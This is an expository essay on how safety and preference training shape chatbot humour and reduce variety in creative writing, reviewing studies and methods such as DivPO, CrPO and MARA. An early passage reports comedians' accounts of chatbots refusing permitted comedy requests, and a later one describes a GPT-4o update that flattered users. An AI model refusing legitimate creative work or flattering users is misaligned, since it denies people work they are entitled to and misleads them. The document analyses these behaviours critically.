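Comedians' complaints help separate the effects of safety rules from blandness. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with twenty comedians who already used AI, half at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and the rest online. Each spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion. On average, they rated the tools 54.6 out of 100 for creative support, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent.

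Many of the complaints were about refusals. One comedian asked for a monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion, while another got a comedy monologue from the perspective of a white man. A third, who writes dark material, said the model seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping. Others couldn't get sexual or offensive jokes. Safety rules caused these refusals, and most participants thought developers could reduce them by changing the filters or the training.

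The comedians were also unimpressed by the material the chatbots did write. Six called it bland or generic, and several found that more detailed prompts didn't help. One compared it to cruise ship comedy from the 1950s, but slightly less racist. Removing the refusals wouldn't have fixed this, because the bland material came from requests the models hadn't refused. Refusals and blandness may still share a cause. Training that penalises offence could make a model's writing cautious even on permitted subjects, and developers often train for harmlessness and helpfulness with the same kind of preference data.

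Safety rules don't remove all jokes at people's expense either. *Not Human, Funnier*, a 2026 study of AI stand-up comedy, draws on earlier research to note that AI humour mostly avoids open jokes about race and gender but sometimes uses milder-looking stereotypes about age, weight or disability.

Mirowski and colleagues criticise training chatbots on labellers' feedback to be helpful, honest and harmless for everyone. Labellers don't know who will tell a joke or to what audience, and a comedian may not need a chatbot to be honest. One participant similarly said that something made to suit everybody will probably be nobody's favourite.

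Other explanations point to an earlier stage of training. Some of the comedians blamed next-word prediction, which they thought could only repeat familiar material. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) found that models were poor at writing jokes but better than paid crowd workers at editing the humour out of funny text. It similarly suggests that learning to predict text favours probable, reasonable wording over a comic twist. Neither study compared a base model with its post-trained version, so they can't show how much preference training contributed. The workshops were also small and used models from 2023, and the researchers asked participants directly about blandness and censorship.

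### Specifying a personality

Developers now have several ways to specify how playful a chatbot should be. One is to let users choose a personality, which partly avoids the problem of using one score for people with different tastes. But if the personalities run on the same model, a reward for one can affect them all. Most users never chose the Nerdy personality, but some of them still got replies that mentioned goblins.

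Some developers also publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe how their models should behave, including their tone. To train a model to follow them, developers still have to turn an aim like "be playful when it suits the conversation" into examples or rewards, and the goblin case shows how much can go wrong at that step.

Character training is one way to reward playfulness. In the method Anthropic described for Claude in 2024, the model writes messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, produces several answers to each, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the intended character. Anthropic then trains a reward model on those rankings. No labellers compare the answers, so their haste and disagreements don't affect the result. But the rankings all come from one model, and if it treats puns as the main sign of wit, training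 will probably produce more puns. Developers have published little about whether character training makes chatbots funnier or their humour more varied.

Users' ratings can shape a chatbot's personality too, sometimes badly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people excessively. The company later published a detailed explanation (Willison, 2025). In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it already used. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone liked an answer because it was witty or because it praised them. Since OpenAI had changed several things at once, it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

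## What happens to creative writing

Creative writing is one of the main uses of chatbots. Jiang and colleagues classed 58 per cent of the open-ended requests in Infinity-Chat as asking for creative content. Researchers have studied what models write on their own and what people write with a model's help. Only a few of these studies compare a base model with a trained one, and without that comparison it is hard to attribute a change in the writing to training.

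### Original poems and pleasant poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four models built on it: Meta's own chatbot and three versions of Tülu 3, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of training.

They began with tasks in which predictability is a fault. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7. The trained models all preferred 7 much more strongly, and Meta's chatbot gave it most of the time. The models then played two games against a program that could see how likely they were to make each move. In rock, paper, scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's likeliest move, and in hide and seek it searched the likeliest hiding place. The table gives wins minus losses per 100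 rounds for the versions with 70 billion parameters:

| Player | Rock, paper, scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's chatbot | −50 | −38 |

Both fine-tuning and DPO made the model easier to predict. Tülu 3's DPO stage started from the fine-tuned version, so the further fall from 6 to −30 in hide and seek comes from training on preference pairs. The 8-billion-parameter versions followed the same pattern. But GPT-4o judged Tülu 3's preference pairs, so the result doesn't show how training on human judgements would have affected the model. A move in a game is also only a word or two, and a model that plays predictably could still write varied stories.

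For the poetry test, West and Potts used the base model, Meta's chatbot and the finished Tülu 3. Each wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones, and the researchers took five poems per model on each subject. Crowd workers then compared random pairs. Some chose the more original poem, some the more pleasant one, and some the one they preferred, in separate tasks so that one question wouldn't influence the answers to another. From 720 comparisons, the researchers ranked the fifteen poems on each subject three times, using a variant of the Bradley-Terry formula. These are the numbers of contests each model won:

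| Contest | Base model | Meta's chatbot | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Most pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Most preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests about once in 81 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Its failure to win any pleasantness contest is much weaker evidence, since that would happen by chance about one time in five.

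Averaged across the four subjects, the preference ranking correlated at 0.34 with the pleasantness ranking and at −0.08 with the originality ranking. With only fifteen poems in each contest, −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero. The crowd workers could evidently recognise originality, but it had almost no bearing on which poem they preferred.

This is a problem for training, because labellers usually report only which answer they prefer. A reward model fitted to these choices would learn to score pleasant poems higher, but originality would have little effect on its scores. Originality could still disappear as a side effect if pleasant poems tend to resemble each other. The coffee poems in West and Potts's paper fit this idea. Both chatbots wrote rhyming verses that start with the aroma, and Tülu 3 called coffee "a soothing friend". The base model wrote about adenosine and neurotransmitters,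 and ended with "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!"

The base model's poems also had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them won a contest. A developer who cares about the typical poem would choose a chatbot, but an editor willing to read many bad poems to find one good one might choose the base model. West and Potts count only the winners, which favours models whose output varies widely in quality. They defend this by arguing that people judge art by its best examples.

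Each poem was compared only about eight times per question, so the individual rankings are rough. Crowd workers may have mistaken oddness for originality. The poetry test also left out the fine-tuned and DPO versions of Tülu 3, so it can't show which stage of training made the poems less original.

### Time is a river

Different companies' models also tend to produce similar writing. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. They plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions. Two groups stood out, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

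They then repeated the measurement on 100 open-ended requests. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81. Both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

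A similarity of 0.81 doesn't mean that the answers share 81 per cent of their content. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but two answers to the same request will be fairly similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using the original answers from 43 of the models. Pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

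Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent in the original study, even though that study used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore do repeat ideas, but much less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors form two clusters. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compared time to. They did this both for the 43 original models, all of which are open, and for 15 more recent ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI:

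| Time compared to | 43 original models | 15 more recent models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 3.3% | 13.6% |

The critics are right that there is no sizeable second cluster, but their correction makes the answers look more uniform, because nine in ten of the original answers contain a river. The critics also tested twelve subjects, including time, love, food and the internet, and found that answers about time were among the least varied, so time was an unusually favourable example for showing uniformity.

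The recent models' lower figure for rivers is weak evidence of progress. Some of these models listed several metaphors, and among the answers that gave only one, 85 per cent used a river. The two sets of models also come from different developers and answered slightly different prompts. Across all twelve subjects, the average similarity between answers from the same recent model was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had reported. By this measure, newer models are about as repetitive as older ones. The measure doesn't cover quality, so the newer models' metaphors could be better written.

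### Would people be more varied?

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many human writers might also use that metaphor. Neither study has human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

Studies have compared models with people on other kinds of text. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) brings together five datasets of ideas, mostly for products or businesses, written by people and by GPT-3 or GPT-4. In all five, the models' ideas were more alike than the people's, by margins ranging from small to very large. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each additional human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each additional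 GPT-4 essay.

These studies compare many people with one or two models. People bring different memories and interests to a task, so a group would probably also produce more varied ideas than any one of its members. This is the right comparison for predicting what happens when thousands of people rely on the same chatbot. It doesn't show that the chatbot is less inventive than a typical person, and because it doesn't separate base models from preference-trained ones, it can't show that preference training is responsible for the narrower range of ideas.

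### Why different models agree

Jiang and colleagues say the cause of the similarity between models is unclear because companies keep their training details private. They suggest that developers in different regions may share data sources, or that models may have learned from text written by other models. Either could explain the matching phrases about iPhone cases, as could the many advertisements in this style on the web. Preference training alone is a poor explanation for exact matches between models from companies that collect their preference data separately.

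But preference training could amplify a resemblance that already exists. Suppose two companies' base models have learned from much the same text, and each compares time to a river in 40 per cent of its answers and to each of six other things in 10 per cent. An answer from one model will use the same metaphor as an answer from the other 22 per cent of the time. If typicality bias then sharpens both models with a γ of 2, rivers rise to 73 per cent of each model's answers, and the metaphors match 54 per cent of the time. This can happen without either company copying the other, as long as both companies' labellers prefer the familiar.

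Fine-tuning could have the same effect, especially if several companies use examples written by the same few models. It removed most of the variety from Olmo 3's stories before preference training began. Both studies mainly compare finished chatbots, and that comparison can't separate these explanations. Researchers could instead prompt several open base models for metaphors about time, count how many compare it to a river, and repeat the test after each stage of training. If the base models' metaphors were already similar, shared text would be the main explanation. If the similarity rose sharply at the preference stage, the tastes of the labellers or AI judges would be a more likely explanation.

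### Essays written with and without a trained model

Repetitive suggestions have wider effects if people use them in their own writing. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports the most informative experiment on this, because it compares essays written with a base model to essays written with a trained one. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers or copyeditors, all native English speakers, to write short essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (the base model davinci) and one with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003, in random order and on three different topics. This produced 300 essays, ten for each topic in each condition.

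Writers could press a key at any point to see five possible continuations, then accept one, edit it or ignore them all. They used the two models similarly, asking for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepting one about 70 per cent of the time. Each model wrote roughly a third of the text.

To compare the essays' content, Padmakumar and He had another language model summarise each one as a list of key points. They then measured how much the wording of the lists overlapped on each topic, and grouped similar points to see how many distinct ones remained:

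| Measure | Writing alone | With the base model | With the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with the trained model overlapped about 8 per cent more than those written alone, a statistically significant difference. Essays written with the base model did not differ significantly from those written alone, but their figures fall between the other two in every row, so the base model may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. A small check of ten essays from each condition found no clear difference in quality.

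The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could also tell whether a person or a model had written each part of an essay. The parts people wrote themselves were equally varied whichever model they used. The extra similarity came from the trained model's suggestions, which were more alike than the base model's. Its five continuations had an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the base model's. People using the trained model had accepted sentences that resembled the ones other writers were accepting, but they hadn't absorbed a common style, at least within a single session.

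This study is the best evidence that training a model can make its users' writing more alike, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. OpenAI's training method for these models also included supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 may have differed from davinci in its original training data as well. A third model with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF would have helped separate these causes. The essays were also arguments about set questions. Fiction writers might reject a predictable continuation more often, or accept it because they are stuck.

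### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Most people who could ask for an idea did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

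Stories by people who could request five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, a measure of how suitable and publishable the story was. Readers also found them better written, more enjoyable and less boring, with more plot twists. They rated the stories slightly less funny, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The less creative writers gained the most. Doshi and Hauser measured creativity beforehand by asking each person for ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7 per cent and brought their stories level with those of high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

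Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories written without AI ideas. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that the writers had built on them.

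Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking for an idea, but readers as a group end up with a narrower range of stories.

Offering people GPT-4's ideas made their stories more alike than offering them no ideas, but the experiment doesn't show that preference training was the reason. If the writers had all consulted the same creative writing teacher, that teacher's favourite plots might also have spread through the group. Testing the role of preference training would require other groups to receive ideas from a base model or from a variety of people.

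### The average effect, and another explanation

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity among the works, and concluded that a bias towards publishing positive results didn't explain it. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. This means that a random AI-assisted work would be closer to its peers than a random unassisted work would be to its own about 59 per cent of the time.

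AI increased similarity more when the task restricted what counted as a suitable idea than when people could think of almost anything. Set topics are common in schools and offices, so the uses of AI that narrow writing most may also be common. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity persists after people stop using AI. That would be a broader effect than in the essay experiment, where the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

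Part of the explanation may be unrelated to training. In comments reported in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the two researchers compare their findings to fixation, a well-known effect in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have afterwards. Examples from a book or a colleague can have this effect too. The main difference is that a chatbot can show similar examples to many people at once.

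Fixation and preference training can together make a group's writing less varied. People who see very different examples may each get stuck on a different idea, which keeps the group varied, but the group narrows if everyone sees much the same example. The essay experiment fits this account, because the base model's suggestions were more varied and the essays written with it were not significantly more alike. If the account is right, preference training reduces the group's variety mainly by making the examples more uniform.

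The participants' motives may also matter. Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for a creative story, so their writers had little to lose by taking the first idea offered. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) notes criticism that many studies overlook how strongly such incentives affect people's behaviour. A novelist whose income depends on standing out might use the same suggestions differently. In most of the research, a person also does the writing while AI helps, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026). The findings may therefore underestimate how similar texts are when a chatbot writes them almost entirely by itself.

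### When a chatbot polishes the draft

Many people write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects style in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The meaning hardly changed, but the texts became more alike in how complex their writing was. The variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent where the reduction was statistically significant.

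The variance fell most when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit posts. But it rose by 23 per cent when the same model corrected the grammar of research abstracts, and Gemini's rephrasing of Reddit posts had no significant effect. The effect therefore depends on the model, the instruction and the kind of text.

Complexity is only one aspect of style, and less variance in it isn't always a loss. A human copyeditor would also reduce that variance by untangling the worst sentences and filling out the most abrupt ones, but the experiment had no human editors for comparison. Rewriting also removed some of what makes writers recognisable. Programs that infer an author's age, gender, politics or personality from a text were less accurate on the rewritten versions, though still better than chance.

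Sourati and colleagues looked for the same trend in published writing, using about 318,000 stories from Reddit, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 research abstracts. Variance in complexity declined after ChatGPT's release in all three. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. The decline in the abstracts had started before ChatGPT existed, and in the news articles the amount of AI-written text didn't predict later changes in variance. It did in the stories, but the test allowed for delays of up to 20 months in a series of only 83 months, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern.

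Sourati and colleagues attribute the smoothing of language to next-word prediction, which they say inherently favours dominant patterns. That can't be the whole explanation. A base model learns only next-word prediction, and at a temperature of 1 it should produce unusual phrasing about as often as it appears in the training text. The base model in the essay experiment did not make people's writing significantly more alike. Post-training is a plausible cause, but Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment can't isolate its effect because it compares human drafts only with the output of finished chatbots.

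A base model wouldn't reliably follow an instruction to polish a text, but a fine-tuned model could replace the chatbots in that experiment. Researchers could have the versions of Tülu 3 from before and after DPO edit the same thousand stories, then measure how much of a writer's style is lost to preference training.

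## Ways to restore variety, and what they cost

Chatbots lose variety at several points in training, so researchers have tried to protect it by changing the choice of preference pairs, the reward, or the fine-tuning examples. Users can also get more variety from a finished chatbot by changing how they ask. Nearly every method increases diversity on the measure its developers chose. How much quality is lost is harder to establish, because reward models and AI judges do most of the grading.

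### Choosing different winners

When developers build DPO pairs with a reward model, they often choose the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. DivPO, the method in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), keeps DPO's training formula, but the winner is a good answer that the chatbot seldom gives, and the loser is a poor answer that the chatbot often gives.

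Suppose a chatbot's answers to our coffee request include these six:

| Answer | Reward | How often the chatbot gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Police-report joke | 1.5 | 30% |
| Depresso joke | 1.2 | 12% |
| Decaf joke | 0.5 | 2% |
| A paragraph on growing coffee | −0.5 | 5% |
| "Coffee is funny because it's hot" | −1.5 | 8% |
| A garbled line about a teapot | −2.5 | 0.1% |

A setting called ρ (rho) determines which answers count as good or poor. The rewards here span 4 points, so with ρ at 30 per cent, answers within 1.2 points of the top are good and those within 1.2 points of the bottom are poor. All three jokes are good, and the method chooses the decaf joke as the preferred answer because it is the rarest. The last two answers are poor, and the method chooses "Coffee is funny because it's hot" as the rejected answer because it is the more common. Training on this pair teaches the chatbot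 to tell the decaf joke more often. The usual method would pair the police-report joke with the garbled line, which would reinforce the chatbot's most common joke and discourage a line it rarely writes.

Lowering ρ to 10 per cent excludes the decaf joke, so DivPO selects the depresso joke instead. When ρ is zero, DivPO selects the same responses as the usual method. Developers can therefore use ρ to set how much reward they will give up for rarity.

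Lanchantin and colleagues first had Llama 3.1 8B invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before DivPO training, the chatbot used the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-4o named only 74 different cities in 10,000 attempts, while the best version of Llama trained with DivPO named about 4,500. The reward checked only the answer's format, not whether the cities existed.

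In this task, distinct names, cities and occupations averaged 54.1 per cent of valid answers with DivPO, more than six times the 8.5 per cent with ordinary DPO. The paper's summary gives the improvement as 45.6 per cent, which is the difference in percentage points. In both cases the chatbot kept generating new answers to learn from during training. This helped DivPO but worsened ordinary DPO's collapse, because as the chatbot's answers became less varied, so did the examples it learned from.

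The other headline figure, a 74.6 per cent increase in "story diversity" over DPO, comes from a task in which models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. Quality, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM, fell by 6.4 per cent. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in eleven of the lists. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average quality score.

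The gain was much smaller in full stories. When the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list of keywords, the DivPO lists led to 15 per cent more distinct words than the DPO lists, and the quality score was 2 per cent lower. Raising ρ to 50 per cent doubled the gain to 30 per cent, with a quality score 7 per cent lower. The DivPO model supplied only the keywords, so the experiment doesn't show how it would write a story itself. In a later test by Deshpande and colleagues, the method tended to choose shorter stories.

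Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, leave the winners alone and change how much each pair counts. Their method, CrPO, gives the winning answer up to four scores:

- diversity, its average distance in meaning from the other winning answers to the same prompt
- novelty, how far the spread of meanings among its words departs from what is usual in those answers
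- surprise, how improbable another language model finds it
- quality, the score from a reward model.

CrPO multiplies the pair's training loss by a weighted sum of these scores. If one pair's winner has a total of 1.6 and another's has 0.4, the first pair's loss gets four times the weight. But the weight depends only on the winner, so CrPO doesn't favor an original answer that lost its comparison. DivPO can make such an answer the winner if its reward is high enough.

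The preference data may matter as much as the weighting. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected more than 200,000 answers that people had given in psychological tests of creativity, each rated for how creative it was. They paired the answers and treated the one with the higher rating as the winner. A model trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO already gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o and the other existing chatbots in the comparison. West and Potts found that originality had almost no bearing on which poems people preferred, so asking raters about creativity directly could make a large difference. But people also wrote all the answers, and training on human writing might have increased variety whatever the raters were asked.

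Adding the quality score to CrPO improved quality but reduced the novelty, diversity or surprise that the training was meant to raise. People also compared CrPO's answers with those of four other models, and the version without the quality score won most clearly. They made only 320 comparisons, about 16 for each pairing of models, all on completing sentences from four prompts. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers from the CrPO models, even to harmless prompts. This may be because their data include tests of malevolent creativity, in which people think up harmful ideas.

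### Changing the reward

The optimal chatbot under the RLHF objective keeps the starting ratio between equally rewarded answers, so a good answer that starts out rare remains rare. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It takes one good answer that the starting model often gives, called the anchor, and raises the rewards of the other good answers until training would make them all equally likely:

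new reward = anchor's reward + β · log(anchor's starting probability / answer's starting probability)

Suppose the police-report joke and the teapot joke both earn 1 point, but the starting model produces the police-report joke 15 times as often. With β at 0.05, the teapot joke's bonus is 0.05 times the logarithm of 15, or 0.135 points. In the formula for the optimal chatbot, this bonus contributes a factor of exp(0.135/0.05), or 15, which cancels the starting model's 15-to-1 ratio.

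MARA also removes differences in reward between answers good enough to pass the cut-off, while answers below it keep their original reward. If the teapot joke had originally earned 0.9 points, its new reward would still be 1.135, and the two jokes would still become equally likely. This protects good answers from small errors by the reward model, but it also discards any real differences in quality between them, so the developer's choice of cut-off matters a great deal.

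GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without lowering quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Applied to long texts, however, the formula could favour length as strongly as any labeller does, unless developers correct for it. This is because it equalises the probabilities of exact texts, and a long text is nearly always less probable than a short one. If every token has a probability of one half, a 200-token story gets a bonus 6.2 points larger than a 20-token one at a β of 0.05. An idea that can be worded in many ways would also get a larger share of the answers than one with few possible wordings.

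A different approach is to make variety the goal of training and quality the condition. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, look for the chatbot with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread answers, among those whose average reward is at least as high as RLHF would achieve. They call the method QEMPO. One version also limits the KL divergence from the starting model, and its ideal result resembles RLHF's with one important change:

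π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^s · exp(c · r(y)), where s is less than 1

Typicality bias raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1, which makes common answers more common. QEMPO raises them to a power below 1, which has the opposite effect. At the settings in Pan and colleagues' main experiments, this power, s, works out at 0.71. If a starting model tells five equally rewarded jokes 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the time, the trained chatbot would tell them about 27, 24, 20, 17 and 12 per cent of the time.

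This correction is too small to offset a strong typicality bias. In the earlier example where the bias raised γ to 3.9 under RLHF, QEMPO's settings would give a power of about 2.8, which still heavily favours the common jokes. The constraint guarantees only that the average reward stays high, and doesn't remove the bias from that reward.

The other version of QEMPO drops the starting model from the formula, so an answer's probability depends only on its reward. This removes any advantage for familiar answers, but also the influence that keeps a chatbot's text fluent. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that whether this helps depends on how good the starting model is.

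Pan and colleagues trained four small Llama and Qwen models on preferences from GPT-4, then tested them on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. Both versions of QEMPO gave more varied answers than RLHF on all four models, and the researchers report no loss of quality by GPT-4o's ratings. A rival method, SPL, usually increased variety, but on Llama 3.1 8B it produced the least varied answers of any method tested and lowered quality.

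### Changing what the model imitates

Changing the preferences or the reward can't undo narrowing that occurs in supervised fine-tuning, where Olmo 3 lost most of the variety in its stories. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) addresses this with fine-tuning examples written jointly by a base model and the chatbot made from it. The base model supplies the next token where many are plausible, while the chatbot supplies punctuation and any token where the choice is fairly certain. Special markers enclose each stretch of the base model's text.

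The chatbot then trains on 12,000 such examples, three for each of 4,000 writing prompts. It learns to write the markers itself and to switch to a looser style between them, so nobody has to run two models when using it. People rated its stories as more creative than the original chatbot's in 70.3 per cent of comparisons. The table shows the change in the effective number of different stories (the Vendi score), along with two automated ratings of quality:

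| Chatbot | Different stories | Relevance to the prompt (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 → 4.7 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 → 4.2 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.3 → 3.9 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.5 → 3.3 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Relevance and coherence fell for all five chatbots, although writing quality rose for four of them. Sahu and colleagues nonetheless describe the diversity gains as coming without a sacrifice in quality. Some of the added variety may come from stories that wander from the prompt, since more stories are possible when the prompt can be ignored. Measuring variety only among stories that stay on topic would show how much of the gain comes from wandering.

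For most models, training on the same jointly written text without the markers produced less varied and lower-quality output, so marking where the looser passages begin and end seems to help. In the same tests of Llama 3.1 8B, CrPO reduced relevance more than CreativeInstruct did, to 3.09, and raised the number of different stories only to 3.9.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) start earlier, when the base model is learning to predict text. They attach notes to each document on its topic, field, main action and the people or things in it. The model learns to write notes as varied as its training text, and then a document that fits them.

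During fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, notes and an answer, but the training corrects the model only on the answer. The model learns to respond well to given notes without learning to prefer the topics common in the fine-tuning data. When someone later asks for a story, the model first writes its own notes, which might specify a lighthouse and an old quarrel, then writes a story to match.

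On stories that began "Once upon a time", a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85 per cent of the gap in semantic diversity between standard fine-tuning and the base model. Some diversity is still lost, possibly because notes and answers depend on the same parameters, so training the answers can also change which notes the model chooses. Springer and colleagues report that the answers were as good as those from standard fine-tuning.

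The main drawback is that developers have to annotate the documents and train the base model on them, so they can't add the method to an existing chatbot. Springer and colleagues also studied only fine-tuning. Preference training afterwards could still favour some kinds of notes over others, unless developers excluded the notes from that stage too.

### More fine-tuning, in two directions

Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more examples made a chatbot's answers less varied. Skobelev and colleagues reported in September 2026 that more fine-tuning data corrects both too little variety and too much. Both results are possible because a model that learns its examples well gives answers about as varied as those examples, so more training on similar examples will reduce variety, while examples from a broad range of people can increase it.

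Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the collision rate, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. They divide the model's rate by that of the people it should resemble. If people tell five coffee jokes 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the time, two of them will tell the same joke 22.5 per cent of the time. If a chatbot tells those jokes 73, 21, 5, 1 and 0 per cent of the time, two of its answers will match 58 per cent of the time. The ratio is 2.6, so the chatbot has less than half the effective range of the people. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the people.

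Fine-tuning four small chatbots on people's answers to three large social surveys brought their typical ratios close to 1 when there was enough data. Three of the four had started between 1.6 and 2.9. For programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. These ratios measured how similar the programs' structures were and covered only valid code.

A theorem supports the general claim. The gap between the two collision rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's, and fine-tuning trains the model to reduce that divergence. The guarantee is useful for short survey answers but weak for stories, because the divergence adds up over every token. If it averages 0.01 per token, a 200-token story has a total of 2, which limits the gap only to about 1.4. That limit is uninformative because two probabilities can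 never differ by more than 1.

The method also requires many answers from the population the chatbot should resemble, and these are easier to collect for surveys than for short stories. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test it on creative writing. A chatbot that matches people's variety also matches their weak answers, unless someone removes those first. Later preference training could also narrow the chatbot's range again after fine-tuning has corrected it.

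### Why a higher temperature is a limited cure

Anyone who controls a model's settings can raise its temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each possible token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a higher T shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

Raising the temperature makes sensible alternatives more likely, but also nonsense. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a chatbot gives the next word of its most likely joke a 99 per cent chance and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over 10,000 other tokens, most of which make no sense there. Together, those tokens have a 50 per cent chance at a temperature of 1.5 and a 91 per cent chance at 2. Discarding the least likely tokens before each draw would prevent this, but in this example it would also leave only the most likely joke.

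Under the formula for typicality bias, training raises the probabilities of equally good answers to the power γ, so a temperature of γ would in theory restore their original proportions. But it would also weaken the chatbot's preference for good answers over bad ones by the same factor. Software also applies temperature to one token at a time, and making each word choice more random is a poor way to get a different plot.

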